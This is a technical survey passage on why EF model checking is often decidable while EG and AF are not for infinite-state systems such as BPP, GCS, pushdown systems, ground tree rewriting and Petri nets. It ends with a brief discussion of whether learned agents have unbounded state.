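If instruction q adds one to a counter and goes to r, the control goes from ready(q) to adding(q), and then to ready(r) together with a new fresh unit. If q tests a counter, the control can take either of two paths:

- for zero: ready(q) → zero(q) → ready(r)
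- for subtracting: ready(q) → take(q) → taken(q) → ready(s)

Here r is the next instruction if the counter is 0, and s is the next one otherwise. After the machine halts, the control alternates between two stages forever. Each stage has its own action, so a one-step test can show whether any process is in that stage.

In the honest run, the control and one unit take turns. When the machine lowers a counter from 2 to 1, the BPP makes six moves:

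| Which process moves | Control afterwards | Units afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (start) | ready(q) | fresh, fresh |
| control | take(q) | fresh, fresh |
| unit | take(q) | marked, fresh |
| control | taken(q) | marked, fresh |
| unit | taken(q) | spent, fresh |
| control | ready(s) | spent, fresh |
| unit | ready(s) | fresh |

The assignment leaves it to the students to find a formula that is true throughout the honest run and eventually false on every other run. The following five conditions are enough:

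1. While the control is in zero(q), the counter that q tests has no fresh unit.
2. While the control is in taken(q), that counter has a marked or a spent unit.
3. A counter has a marked unit only while the control is in take(q) or taken(q) for an instruction q that tests this counter.
4. A counter has a spent unit only while the control is in taken(q) for such an instruction, or in a ready stage.
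5. No counter has a marked unit and a spent unit at the same time.

Each condition is a Boolean combination of one-step tests. For example, the first forbids states in which the action of zero(q) and the action of a fresh unit are both possible. The table shows that the honest run satisfies all five conditions while it subtracts. Adding and the path for zero violate none of them, since no unit moves during either.

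Most cheats break a condition almost immediately:

- If the control takes the path for zero while the counter is above 0, it breaks condition 1.
- If it takes the path for subtracting while the counter is 0, there is no unit to mark. The control then breaks condition 2 when it moves to taken(q).
- If a unit of the other counter moves, or a unit moves while the machine isn't subtracting, it becomes marked at the wrong time and breaks condition 3.
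- If the spent unit disappears too early, the run breaks condition 2. If it's still there when the control leaves ready(s), the run breaks condition 4.

Marking two units is a less obvious cheat, because all five conditions still hold right afterwards, but every continuation eventually breaks one of them. If one of the marked units becomes spent while the control is in take(q), that breaks condition 4. If it becomes spent while the control is in taken(q), the other unit is still marked, which breaks condition 5. If the control moves on to ready(s), the marked units break condition 3. The run can delay this only by marking more units, and the counter has only finitely many.

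The honest run is therefore the only infinite run on which all five conditions always hold. Writing "honest" for their conjunction, the machine halts exactly when this formula is true:

not EG (honest and not halted)

By the duality between EG and AF, the formula can also be written as

AF (not honest, or halted)

In this form, it means that every run eventually either cheats or halts. Esparza and Kiehn express halting with an AF formula of this kind. If the machine halts, the honest run reaches the halting state and every other run cheats, so the formula is true. If the machine never halts, the honest run is a counterexample.

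### Doing without choice

MPRI's construction uses choice only where the control at a testing instruction can start either of two paths. Esparza and Kiehn's theorem holds even for BPPs without the choice operator. In these BPPs, each type of process has at most one rule, so runs differ only in which process moves next.

This is enough to simulate a test. One way is to give every instruction, and each of the two paths of a test, its own process that cycles through idle, active and finishing stages. These processes all exist from the start and run in parallel. To pass from one instruction to the next, the old process moves from active to finishing, the new one moves from idle to active, and then the old one returns to idle. The formula lists the permitted combinations of stages.

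At a test, either of two processes could become active next, one for each path. Whichever moves first determines the path, a choice the control made in MPRI's version. The formula permits the path for zero only if the counter has no units. Other processes that cycle in the same way can produce the units, and the formula again fixes when they may move.

Three stages are necessary because, with only an idle and an active stage, the new process could become active and then go straight back to idle. The BPP could repeat this forever while visiting only permitted states. With three stages, an active process must pass through finishing before it returns to idle, and the formula can exclude states in which the new process and the old one are both finishing.

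### The border between AG and AF

For BPP, model checking is decidable for the logic EF, which includes AG, but undecidable for the logic EG, which includes AF.

Model checking is undecidable even for simple formulas. In both reductions, EG appears only once, and the formula inside it uses only Boolean connectives, basic conditions and one-step tests. Restricting the logic to a single EG or AF therefore doesn't restore decidability if it still allows one-step tests.

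The undecidability doesn't come from the expressive power of the systems either. Esparza's *Decidability of model checking for infinite-state concurrent systems* (1997) reports that model checking is decidable for Petri nets with the linear-time mu-calculus, an expressive linear-time logic. Yet it is undecidable for BPP, which are much less powerful than Petri nets, with a weak branching-time logic, a fragment of UB (roughly CTL without "until").

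Decidability also depends on how one defines the behaviour of parallel processes. Esparza and Kiehn's undecidability result is for a logic equivalent to the very expressive CTL* and uses the usual *interleaving* semantics, in which a run puts all moves into a single sequence. They also prove that the problem becomes decidable under a standard *partial-order* interpretation, which orders two moves only if one depends on the other.

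The reduction depends on interleaving. Once a unit exists, its moves are independent of the control's, and the honest run differs from many cheating runs only in the order of these independent moves. In the table, for instance, a unit becomes marked after the control enters take(q) and before it enters taken(q). A partial-order interpretation leaves independent moves unordered, so a formula can't use their order to tell honest runs from cheating ones.

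## Which ingredient of EG causes the undecidability?

The undecidability proofs use three things that plain reachability lacks, and any of them could be the cause. The run is infinite, the formula contains one-step tests, and the natural procedure for EG shrinks a set of states, whereas the one for EF enlarges it. One way to test an ingredient is to remove it and see whether the problem becomes decidable. Another is to look for a decidable problem that already contains it.

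### The infinite run

Take the GCS that loosely simulates a two-counter machine, and replace EG with "until":

E(no step to err is possible U halted)

This formula is true if some run reaches the halting state and no earlier state on that run allows an erroneous step. As in the proof for EG, only an honest run can meet this condition, so the formula is true exactly when the machine halts. The problem is therefore undecidable even though the formula concerns only finite runs.

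The same replacement works for BPP, with the formula E(honest U (honest and halted)). The last state must also be honest, because otherwise a run could mark two units in its final subtraction and halt before breaking any condition.

Löding (2002), in *Model-Checking Infinite Systems Generated by Ground Tree Rewriting*, gives an until formula of this kind for systems whose states are finite trees with labelled nodes and whose steps replace one subtree with another. To simulate a Turing machine, Löding stores the tape to the left of the head in one branch and the rest in another. When the head moves left, a symbol must pass between the branches, but no rule can change both at once. Instead, one branch guesses the symbol and adds it, the other removes its last symbol, and both go through numbered stages. Every tree in which the stages are out of step or the two symbols differ belongs to a set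 of error trees, and a run that avoids this set simulates the Turing machine.

Löding's results cover five operators, including two new ones. EGF p means some run visits p-states infinitely often, and EFG p means some run eventually stays in p-states forever.

| Operator | Infinite run? | Where p must be true | Ground tree rewriting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EF p | no | at one state | decidable |
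| EGF p | yes | at infinitely many states, with any gaps | decidable |
| E(p U q) | no | at every state before q | undecidable |
| EG p | yes | at every state | undecidable |
| EFG p | yes | at every state from some point on | undecidable |

The third column separates the decidable operators from the undecidable ones, but the need for an infinite run does not. EF and EGF don't constrain the run between the states where p must be true, while the other three operators constrain an unbroken stretch of it. Löding's decidable logic lets formulas freely nest EF and EGF with negation and one-step operators, so infinite runs and one-step tests can occur together without causing undecidability.

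GCS fit the same pattern. Bozzelli and Pinchinat show that an algorithm can decide in polynomial space whether a GCS has an infinite run, and whether it has one that satisfies a given condition infinitely often.

In some other systems, though, the infinite run does cause the undecidability. Reachability is decidable for lossy counter machines, whose counters may drop at any moment, as *Initial Limit Datalog* (2021) notes. The existence of an infinite run is also decidable, by a result on well-structured systems that *Branch-Well-Structured Transition Systems and Extensions* (2022) generalises. But no algorithm can decide whether some run visits a given control state infinitely often, as *One-clock synthesis problems* (2026) notes, citing earlier work. *On Termination for Faulty Channel Machines* (2008) lists the same problem as undecidable for machines with lossy message queues.

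Here, repeating a simulation can exclude errors. A lossy machine first puts any number of units into a spare counter. It then simulates a two-counter machine, taking a unit from the spare counter for each addition and returning one for each subtraction. Whenever the simulated machine halts, the lossy machine moves all remaining units back to the spare counter and restarts the simulation.

Once the simulation has begun, the total number of units can't grow, so only finitely many losses can occur. If the lossy machine restarts infinitely often, some complete simulation must be free of losses, so the two-counter machine halts. Conversely, if the two-counter machine halts, the lossy machine can repeat the correct simulation forever, given enough units.

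This trick doesn't work for GCS, because a cheating step there doesn't use anything up. A GCS can raise a counter by too much again and again.

### The one-step test

In the proof for GCS, the test for a step to err has a single purpose, which is to detect that a counter has changed by more than 1. Other conditions can do the same. Löding's error trees form a plain set of states, with no test for possible moves. In the GCS, an until formula can replace the test:

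E(in check(p) U in err)

Both kinds of step from check(p) leave it immediately, so this formula is true at check(p) exactly when a step to err is possible. This makes it less surprising that Čerāns's undecidability result for full CTL needs no one-step operators.

If nothing replaces the test, however, the problem becomes decidable. The GCS in the proof is an integral relational automaton, which only compares values. *CTL\* model checking for data-aware dynamic systems with arithmetic* (2022) reports that model checking these automata is decidable for the existential fragment of CTL\*, a logic that combines CTL with linear temporal logic. Formulas in this fragment can require that some run has a property, but they cannot require that every run does, even through negation.

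If p is a combination of comparisons between values, EG p belongs to this fragment. EG is therefore decidable for such conditions even on the system used in the undecidability proof. It becomes undecidable on that system when the condition includes "no step to err is possible".

The proof depends on the word "no" in "no step to err is possible", which makes the condition a statement about every move from the current state. The formula therefore requires one run on which a statement about *all* next moves is true at every state. Without the "no", the condition would require only one suitable move, and a formula could require it at every state and still belong to the existential fragment.

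With larger gaps, the one-step test is again unnecessary. Bozzelli and Pinchinat consider formulas that can contain gap clauses such as x₁ − y ≥ 2, but not their negations. They prove that model checking GCS is decidable for the existential fragment of this logic and undecidable for the universal one. Negation lets an algorithm for EF answer AG questions, but it doesn't let an algorithm for the existential fragment handle the universal one, because negating a universal formula can produce a negated gap clause, which the existential fragment doesn't allow.

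The simulation of a two-counter machine gives an example:

AF (halted, or a counter has just changed by 2 or more)

This formula needs only clauses that the logic allows. Its negation is the EG formula from the undecidability proof, with the one-step test replaced by clauses the logic lacks, such as x₁ − y ≤ 1.

For BPP, the effect of removing one-step tests is easiest to see in linear-time logic over actions. Its formulas describe only the actions a run performs, not the actions that were possible but didn't happen. Suppose the control takes the path for zero while a fresh unit still exists. If the unit never moves, the run performs the same actions as an honest run in which the counter is 0. No linear-time formula can distinguish the two runs, but a one-step test can, because the unit's action is possible only in the first.

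Esparza's decidability theorem for Petri nets and the linear-time mu-calculus also covers BPP. *Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (To and Libkin, 2009) states that model checking linear temporal logic on infinite runs of BPP is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that it needs exponential memory in the worst case. If finite runs also count, the problem remains decidable but becomes at least as hard as reachability in arbitrary Petri nets.

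### Sets that grow and sets that shrink

Each operator corresponds to a *fixed point*, a set that a certain operation leaves unchanged. Write P and Q for the sets of states where p and q are true, and Pre(X) for the states that can reach X in one step. Then:

- EF p is the smallest set X with X = P ∪ Pre(X).
- E(p U q) is the smallest set X with X = Q ∪ (P ∩ Pre(X)).
- EG p is the largest set X with X = P ∩ Pre(X).

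One computes a smallest fixed point by starting with the empty set and applying the operation repeatedly, so the set grows. One computes a largest fixed point the same way, but starting with the set of all states, so the set shrinks.

The direction of the fixed point, smallest or largest, can't be the cause, because the until operator is a smallest fixed point and still undecidable for GCS. EGF is further evidence, since it is a largest fixed point with a smallest one nested inside, yet it is decidable for ground tree rewriting and, at least for plain conditions, for GCS.

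The direction can still defeat a particular procedure. Take a GCS with one variable, which can only decrease:

x > x′ ≥ 0

To find the states with an infinite run, the procedure starts with all integers and repeatedly discards the states that have no successor left in the set. This leaves x ≥ 1, then x ≥ 2, then x ≥ 3 and so on. The correct answer is the empty set, but no round produces it. The termination algorithm of Bozzelli and Pinchinat does, and it computes the correct set for every GCS. The procedure's failure to terminate therefore doesn't prove undecidability, which would require ruling out every algorithm, as a reduction does.

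This procedure does even worse on the two-variable countdown from the discussion of reachability, where a step that lowers y may raise x to any value. After n rounds, the set contains the states that can start a run of n steps. The state (0, 1) remains in the set after every round, although no infinite run starts there.

Even the intersection of all the finite rounds, y ≥ 1, is not the right answer here. Another infinite series of rounds starting from that set has the intersection y ≥ 2, the one after that y ≥ 3, and so on. The set becomes empty only after infinitely many infinite series. Bozzelli and Pinchinat can nevertheless decide both whether all runs from a state end and whether their lengths have an upper bound. All runs from (0, 1) end, but their lengths have no upper bound.

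Whether such a procedure stops depends on the shape of the sets and on whether they grow or shrink. A set is *upward closed* if it contains every state that is larger than one of its members. Under a well-quasi-order, a growing sequence of upward-closed sets must eventually stop growing. The complements of such sets are *downward closed*, so a shrinking sequence of downward-closed sets must eventually stop shrinking. In the natural numbers, the sets x ≥ 1, x ≥ 2 and so on are upward closed but shrink, so neither guarantee applies.

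Baier, Bertrand and Schnoebelen (2006) generalize this in *On computing fixpoints in well-structured regular model checking*, proving that a fixed-point computation converges if each round takes an upward closure. *Solving Stochastic Büchi Games on Infinite Arenas with a Finite Attractor* (2012) states a version that also covers largest fixed points, for which each round takes a downward closure instead.

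### Degrees of undecidability

For systems that can run arbitrary programs, EF and EG are both undecidable, but they needn't be equally hard. Logicians classify undecidable problems by the kind of evidence that a correct answer requires:

- Σ⁰₁ contains the semi-decidable problems, in which every yes-answer has finite evidence that an algorithm can check.
- Π⁰₁ contains their complements, in which every no-answer has such evidence.
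- Σ¹₁ contains problems in which the evidence for a yes-answer may have to be an infinite sequence.

EF p is in Σ⁰₁ because searching the tree of runs semi-decides it. If every state has a finite, computable list of successors, the search can confirm every case where EG p is false, so EG p is in Π⁰₁. The search always ends in these cases because of König's lemma: an infinite tree in which every node has finitely many children has an infinite branch.

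Counter machines show that neither bound can be improved. *Undecidable propositional bimodal logics and one-variable first-order linear temporal logics with counting* (2014) lists reachability for them as Σ⁰₁-hard and the existence of an infinite run as Π⁰₁-hard. With finite branching, EF is therefore Σ⁰₁-complete and EG is Π⁰₁-complete, so an oracle for the halting problem could decide both.

With infinite branching, König's lemma no longer applies. For example, the tree of runs from (0, 1) in the countdown is infinite but has no infinite branch. To and Libkin show how much harder such questions can be for *automatic* systems, whose states are words and whose steps a finite automaton can recognise by reading the old and new words side by side. For these systems, reachability is Σ⁰₁-complete, but deciding whether some run visits a given set infinitely often is Σ¹₁-complete, so it would remain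 undecidable even with the ability to solve every halting problem.

With infinite branching, EG can be just as hard, because a timer can turn the question of whether a run visits a given set of states infinitely often into an EG question. The timer is a number that every step must lower, except that a step from the given set may reset it to any value. A run can continue forever only if it keeps returning to the set before the timer runs out. Conversely, if a run of the original system returns infinitely often, each reset can set the timer high enough to last until the next visit. The construction needs infinite branching because the time between visits may have no upper bound.

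A GCS can contain such a timer, since it can require t > t′ ≥ 0 and can also let t′ be any natural number. With the timer added to the simulation of a nondeterministic two-counter machine, a single EG formula can express that the machine returns to a given instruction infinitely often. This problem is Σ¹₁-complete, so EG on GCS is much harder than the halting problem. An until question on the same system is only in Σ⁰₁. For GCS, then, requiring an infinite run can raise the degree of undecidability, but it doesn't cause the undecidability.

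In automatic systems whose steps never change the length of a word, EF and EG no longer differ in decidability. Only finitely many states are reachable from any starting state, so every infinite run repeats a state and a search can find the loop. The problem is undecidable only for infinite sets of starting states. To and Libkin show that asking whether some starting state has the property is then Σ⁰₁-complete, and asking whether all of them do is Π⁰₁-complete.

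### How a condition on every state changes the system

The remaining explanation is that EG imposes a condition on every state of a run. EG p is true at a state if an infinite run from it still exists after we delete every state where p is false. E(p U q) is true if a run can reach q using only the remaining states until the last step. EF requires no deletion. An EG or until question about one system is therefore a simpler question about a restricted system, which may be much more powerful than the original.

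For a GCS, the result depends on p. If p is a conjunction of the clauses that a GCS may use in its steps, adding them to every step gives another GCS. EG p then reduces to whether a GCS has an infinite run, which is decidable. But deleting the states in which a counter has just changed by 2 or more leaves only counter changes of exactly 1, which turns the GCS into a two-counter machine.

In a BPP, deleting the states where the control is in zero(q) and a fresh unit exists creates a test for zero. A linear-time formula over actions can't create such a test. Checking the formula amounts to running the BPP together with a finite automaton that follows the BPP's actions, and the combination is a Petri net. Petri nets are more powerful than BPPs, but they still can't test for zero, and the questions relevant to checking the formula remain decidable.

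To and Libkin's main theorem contains a similar requirement. Linear temporal logic is decidable for a class of automatic systems if an algorithm can compute an automaton for the reachability relation, and if combining a system from the class with a finite-state system always gives another system in the class. Pushdown systems, which have finite control and a stack, meet both conditions. To and Libkin also prove that the first condition isn't enough by itself. They show that there is an automatic system whose reachability relation a finite automaton can recognise, but whose combination with a certain finite-state system has undecidable reachability.

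Ground tree rewriting is another example. Full linear temporal logic over actions is undecidable for it, but To and Libkin prove that a fragment with only "eventually" and "always" is decidable. An algorithm can therefore decide whether some infinite run uses only permitted *actions*. One can delete the rules for the other actions, and the result is still a ground tree rewriting system. Whether some infinite run visits only permitted *states* is undecidable, because deleting states can make the two branches of the tree depend on each other.

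Esparza and Kiehn's decidability result for partial-order semantics fits this explanation too. If a formula can't fix the order of independent moves, it can't use a condition on states to synchronise the processes.

The operator EF never restricts the system in this way, but the logic EF can still be undecidable, as it is for Petri nets, because an algorithm must also handle nested formulas.

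## For which classes of infinite-state system does the split hold?

Whether EF and EG differ in decidability depends on the kind of memory a system has and how its steps can use it. In the table, the condition p in a single question EG p may combine basic conditions on the state with one-step tests. If an entry names a complexity class, the problem is decidable.

| Class | EF p | Logic EF | EG p | Logic EG |
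| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-counter systems | polynomial time | P^NP-complete | polynomial time | in PSPACE |
| Pushdown systems | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete | polynomial time | EXPTIME-complete |
| BPP | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete | undecidable | undecidable |
| GCS | PSPACE-complete | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| PA and PAD processes | decidable | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
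| Ground tree rewriting | polynomial time | decidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Petri nets | Ackermann-complete | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Lossy channel systems | decidable | decidable | decidable if p concerns only the control state | full CTL undecidable |
| Two-counter and Turing machines | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable | undecidable |
| Two-counter machines that can always pause | undecidable | undecidable | decidable | decidable |

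Model checking is decidable for the logic EF but undecidable for the logic EG on BPP, GCS, PA and PAD processes, and on ground tree rewriting systems.

### One stack or one counter

Each step of a pushdown system depends only on the control state and the top stack symbol, and replaces that symbol with zero or more symbols. Such systems are a natural model of programs with recursive procedure calls, where the stack holds the return addresses.

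A single EG question about a pushdown system can be decided without a more powerful model. If p is a one-step test, its truth depends only on the control state and the top stack symbol, which determine the possible moves. An algorithm can therefore decide EG p by removing the rules for every combination of control state and top symbol that makes p false. The result is another pushdown system, and EG p is true exactly when p holds at the start and this new system has an infinite run.

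In a nested formula, p may depend on the whole stack. For example, whether EF "error" is true can depend on a return address far below the top. Göller reports a theorem of Bouajjani, Esparza and Maler that if a finite automaton can recognise a set of states by reading the stack, another can recognise all the states from which the system can reach that set. The system can run such an automaton from the bottom of the stack upwards and store, with each symbol, the automaton's state after reading everything beneath it. Whether p is true then depends only on the control state and the top symbol again.

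For pushdown systems, EF and EG model checking are both decidable but differ in complexity. *Branching-Time Model Checking of One-Counter Processes* (Göller and Lohrey, 2009) lists the logic EF as PSPACE-complete and CTL as EXPTIME-complete, and notes that the exponential-time lower bound holds even for the logic EG. A single EF or EG question takes only polynomial time, so the difference arises from nesting the operators.

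A one-counter system is a pushdown system whose stack has only one symbol besides the bottom marker, so the stack represents a number. The job program from the beginning is an example. One-counter systems have both the exact steps that a GCS lacks and the test for zero that a BPP lacks, but with only one counter, EG is still decidable.

Göller and Lohrey prove that, for large counter values, whether any given CTL formula holds in a given control state is periodic in the counter value. Suppose a system alternates between control states a and b, subtracting 1 from its counter at each step, and stops at 0. If it starts in a, it stops in a exactly when the counter started at an even value. A loop through three control states can test for divisibility by 3.

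Let k be the number of control states and K the least common multiple of the numbers from 1 to k. Past a certain threshold, the truth value of every EF formula repeats with period K, however deeply its operators are nested. But each EG placed around another EG multiplies the period in the theorem by K. With ten control states, K is 2520, so the theorem gives a period of 2520³, or about 16 billion, for three nested EGs. The true period may be much shorter, but this growth is a possible source of the extra computation EG requires.

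The proof works by shortening runs. A run that descends far enough must pass through the same control state at two counter values that differ by a multiple of the inner formula's period. Cutting out the part between them shifts the rest of the run by that multiple, so the inner formula still holds where it held before. An algorithm therefore only needs to examine counter values up to the threshold and one period beyond it.

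For one-counter systems, model checking is P^NP-complete for the logic EF and PSPACE-complete for CTL. CTL is harder only if P^NP and PSPACE differ, just as the gap for pushdown systems depends on PSPACE and EXPTIME being different. Most researchers believe that both pairs differ.

The gap needs no such assumption if the counter's steps can add or subtract large numbers written in binary. Göller reports that model checking is then PSPACE-complete for the logic EF, while checking even one fixed CTL formula can require exponential space. By the space hierarchy theorem, some problems solvable in exponential space can't be solved in polynomial space. If the amounts can also be parameters with no fixed value, model checking becomes undecidable even for the logic EF.

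### Creating processes and consuming them

Richard Mayr arranged pushdown systems, BPP, Petri nets and several others in a single hierarchy. Kučera and Jančar, in *Equivalence-Checking on Infinite-State Systems*, define its classes compactly. A state is an expression built from named processes, which can run in sequence or in parallel. A rule replaces one part of this expression with another, and the classes differ only in what may appear on each side of a rule:

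| Class | Left side | Right side | Logic EF | Logic EG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BPA | one process | sequence | decidable | decidable |
| Pushdown systems | sequence | sequence | decidable | decidable |
| BPP | one process | parallel | decidable | undecidable |
| PA | one process | anything | decidable | undecidable |
| PAD | sequence | anything | decidable | undecidable |
| Petri nets | parallel | parallel | undecidable | undecidable |
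| PAN | parallel | anything | undecidable | undecidable |

Basic Process Algebra (BPA) is a pushdown system with a single control state. A PA rule could replace a process X with "Y and Z in parallel, then W", so that W starts only when both have finished. In PAD, a rule can also have a sequence on its left-hand side, which lets a subroutine return a value. When the subroutine finishes, it leaves a process that represents the value, and a rule can replace this process together with the next part of the caller.

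The logic EG is undecidable in every class whose rules can create parallel processes, because each of these classes contains BPP. The logic EF is decidable unless rules can consume several parallel processes in one step, which is how processes synchronise. The split therefore holds for exactly BPP, PA and PAD.

In *Model Checking PA-Processes* (1996), Mayr proved that the logic EF is decidable for PA. Five years later, Mayr extended this result to PAD, which contains both PA and pushdown systems, and showed that EF is undecidable for Petri nets and even for parallel pushdown automata, which are BPP with a finite control shared by all the processes. EF remains decidable when a finite control is added to BPA, which gives pushdown systems, but becomes undecidable when one is added to BPP, because the processes can then communicate through the control.

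Reachability is decidable for every class in the hierarchy, even the most general, which places no restrictions on either side of a rule. Plain safety checks are therefore decidable for all these classes too.

The decision procedure for PA and PAD can take extremely long to run. Göller and Anthony Widjaja Lin proved that EF model checking is *non-elementary* even for two BPA systems running side by side without communicating, which means that no tower of exponentials of fixed height bounds the running time. This growth comes from nesting in the formula, so the result doesn't apply to single reachability questions.

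### Memory in the form of a tree

A ground tree rewriting system, whose steps replace one subtree with another, is essentially a pushdown system if its trees don't branch. According to *The First-Order Theory of Ground Tree Rewrite Graphs* (2011), a system with branching trees can model programs whose threads start subthreads, and those subthreads may finish and return values to their parents.

Löding decides reachability with an automaton that reads trees from the leaves upwards and assigns a state to each subtree. The automaton initially accepts only the target trees. If a rule replaces t₁ with t₂, and the automaton can assign state q to t₂, the algorithm adds a transition that lets it assign q to t₁. The algorithm repeats this step until it can add no new transitions.

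For example, write c(a) for a node c with the leaf a below it, and suppose that one rule replaces a with c(a) and another replaces b with c(b). The target is the tree with root d and the branches c(c(a)) and b. The automaton needs a state for each part of this tree:

- q₀ for a
- q₁ for c(a)
- q₂ for c(c(a))
- a state for b, and an accepting state for the whole tree

Because a can become c(a), the algorithm lets a have state q₁ as well. The automaton gives state q₂ to c above any subtree with state q₁, so c(a) can now have state q₂, and a second addition lets a have it too. The automaton now accepts the target and the trees made by replacing the target's left branch with c(a) or a. These are exactly the trees from which the system can reach the target. The other rule adds nothing, since the automaton has no state for c(b).

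Once started, the algorithm adds transitions but no states, and only finitely many transitions are possible between the existing states, so it always stops. Repeating the construction for each EF in a formula, and taking complements for negation, decides the whole logic.

Unlike a stack, a tree under these two rules has a left and a right branch that can each grow independently to any length. The states therefore form an infinite grid, with one coordinate for each branch.

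For pushdown systems, Rabin's tree theorem gives an algorithm for monadic second-order logic, an expressive logic with variables for sets of states. EG p is easy to state in this logic: some set of p-states contains the current state, and every state in the set has a successor in the set. The logic is undecidable on an infinite grid, so this method does not give an algorithm for EG there. *The First-Order Theory of Ground Tree Rewrite Graphs* also reports Löding's theorem that the graph of a ground tree rewriting system has bounded tree width, meaning roughly that it resembles a tree, if and only if it is the graph of a pushdown system.

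That alone doesn't prove EG undecidable, since EG uses only a small part of monadic second-order logic. Löding's proof simulates a Turing machine, using EG's condition on every state along the path to keep the two branches synchronized.

Model checking for the logic EF is again non-elementary here, and Göller and Lin prove that this holds even for formulas with only two levels of nested EF operators. With one level, the problem is complete for P^NEXP, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for nondeterministic exponential time. It is then elementary, though still very hard.

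### Petri nets

Ernst Mayr (not the Richard Mayr of the EF results) gave the first complete proof that reachability is decidable for Petri nets in 1981. The problem is Ackermann-complete, which took another forty years to prove. Jérôme Leroux and Sylvain Schmitz proved the upper bound in 2019, and two independent papers, one by Leroux and the other by Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved the matching lower bound in 2021. The Ackermann function takes x to Fₓ(x), where F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on are the functions that bounded the search for GCS, so it eventually outgrows every function in that family.

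Many safety properties are much easier to check. To verify that a place never holds more than three tokens, an algorithm only has to decide whether the net can reach a state with at least four tokens in that place and any number in the other places. This is the coverability problem, which is solvable in exponential space.

The logic EF is undecidable because it can compare two nets. Esparza and Nielsen recount that Michael Rabin proved, without publishing it, that no algorithm can decide whether every state reachable in one net is also reachable in another. Take two nets A and B with the same places. A larger net can run A for a while, then switch to running B's transitions backwards. From a state m, the backward run can arrive at B's initial state exactly when B can reach m. So every state reachable in A is reachable in B exactly when this formula is true:

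AG (if the net has just switched, then EF "B's initial state")

An algorithm for the logic EF would therefore solve Rabin's problem.

Yet some nested questions that matter in practice are decidable. A Petri net is *live* if AG EF "t is possible" holds for every transition t, meaning that no transition ever becomes permanently impossible. Michel Hack showed that deciding liveness is equivalent to deciding reachability. It is also decidable whether a given state is a *home state*, which is a state the net can return to from every reachable state.

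More generally, a set H is a *home space* if the net can reach H from every reachable state, which is the property AG EF H. David de Frutos Escrig and Colette Johnen proved in 1989 that this property is decidable when H is a linear set. In 2023, Petr Jančar and Leroux extended the result to all semilinear sets, which include every set definable in Presburger arithmetic.

A home-space question, AG EF H, requires every reachable state to have a path to H. In Rabin's problem, the formula about A and B requires a path only from states in which the net has just switched. The net may therefore reach a dead end later, while running B's transitions backwards, without making the formula false. This small difference is enough to make the question undecidable.

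Petri nets include BPP, so even a single EG question is undecidable for them in general, but EG is decidable for many particular conditions. For example, to check EG "place s holds at most 3 tokens", one can add a second place that always holds the remaining capacity, and make each transition that adds a token to s take one from the second place. The result is still a Petri net, and whether it has an infinite run is decidable. Undecidability comes from conditions that link places and so create a test for zero, as in the proof for BPP.

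Often, though, an infinite run is only of interest if it doesn't neglect some transition forever. Esparza and Nielsen compare three ways of making this precise, and ask in each case whether a net has an infinite run of the required kind:

- In an *impartial* run, every transition occurs infinitely often. The question is decidable in exponential space.
- In a *just* run, every transition that is always possible from some point on occurs infinitely often. The question is decidable and at least as hard as reachability.
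- In a *fair* run, every transition that is possible infinitely often occurs infinitely often. The question is Σ¹₁-complete, so it is harder than the halting problem.

The question is decidable for just runs but highly undecidable for fair runs, although the two definitions differ only in whether a transition must remain possible or become possible again and again.

An *inhibitor arc* adds a test for zero to a Petri net by allowing a transition only if a certain place is empty. Esparza and Nielsen report that reachability, too, becomes undecidable with two such arcs, but is still decidable with one, as Klaus Reinhardt proved.

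### Channels that lose messages

A lossy channel system consists of finite-state processes that send messages through unbounded queues, which may lose any message at any time. If the queues never lost messages, the system could simulate a Turing machine. Parosh Abdulla and Bengt Jonsson proved in the 1990s that reachability and inevitability are both decidable for lossy channel systems.

Losses make these problems easier because a state with extra messages can lose them and then do whatever the state without them could do. The states that satisfy an EF formula therefore form an upward-closed set. By Higman's lemma, a counterpart of Dickson's lemma for sequences of messages, a growing series of such sets eventually stops growing. Finite automata can describe these sets and their complements, which makes the whole logic EF decidable.

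For EG p, where p concerns only the control state, Alain Finkel and Philippe Schnoebelen describe a forward search that explores all runs that keep p true. It stops following a run when it reaches a state that matches an earlier one except perhaps for extra messages. The system can then lose any extra messages, return to the earlier state and repeat the loop forever with p still true. Higman's lemma guarantees that every infinite run contains such a pair of states. Since each state has only finitely many successors, the search ends, and if it finds no loop, EG p is false.

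This method can't decide whether some run visits a control state q infinitely often. The first loop on a run may not pass through q, so the search would have to continue past that loop, with no limit on how far. No other method can decide this either, as the discussion of lossy machines and restarts showed.

Ground tree rewriting is the reverse case. An algorithm can decide whether p holds infinitely often on some run, but not whether p holds at every state of some run. Abdulla and Jonsson also proved that full CTL is undecidable for lossy channel systems, so the decidability of EG there doesn't extend to all formulas that contain it.

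### When EG is the easier operator

Suppose we give every state of a two-counter machine an extra move that leaves the state unchanged, so the machine can pause at any time.

Pausing doesn't affect which states the machine can reach, so even a single EF question remains undecidable. But if a formula p is true in the current state, the machine can pause there forever, and p stays true. If p is false, then EG p is false too. EG p is therefore equivalent to p, and deleting every EG from a formula doesn't change its meaning. Only Boolean connectives, basic conditions and one-step operators remain, and an algorithm can evaluate these by examining finitely many states, so the logic EG is decidable for these machines.

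The split between EF and EG therefore holds only for particular classes of system, and EF is not the easier operator in every class. Even in a class where the split holds, it does not apply to many individual systems. For example, EG is trivial for any GCS that can always take a step that leaves all its variables unchanged.

The dual operator AF becomes trivial in the same way. If a system may pause forever, a property is inevitable only if it already holds. AF is informative about such a system only if we disregard the runs that eventually only pause. Removing the pauses from any other run gives an infinite run of the original system through the same states, so deciding AF is then as hard as it was before the pauses were added.

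## Do learned agents have unbounded state, and of what kind?

Checking a learned agent requires describing the agent, its memory and its environment as a single transition system. Decidability is in doubt only if this system has infinitely many states, in which case it depends on how the system's transitions use the memory.

### The finite-hardware objection

Every deployed agent runs on hardware with a fixed number of bits. The hardware therefore has finitely many states, so exhaustive search decides EF, AG, EG and AF. Taken literally, this makes every undecidability result irrelevant to real agents.

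The problem is the number of states. A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and carries a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin point out in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) that a recurrent network with D hidden units of k bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(kD) states, so even a toy network with 32 hidden units of 16 bits has 2^512 states, or about 10^154.

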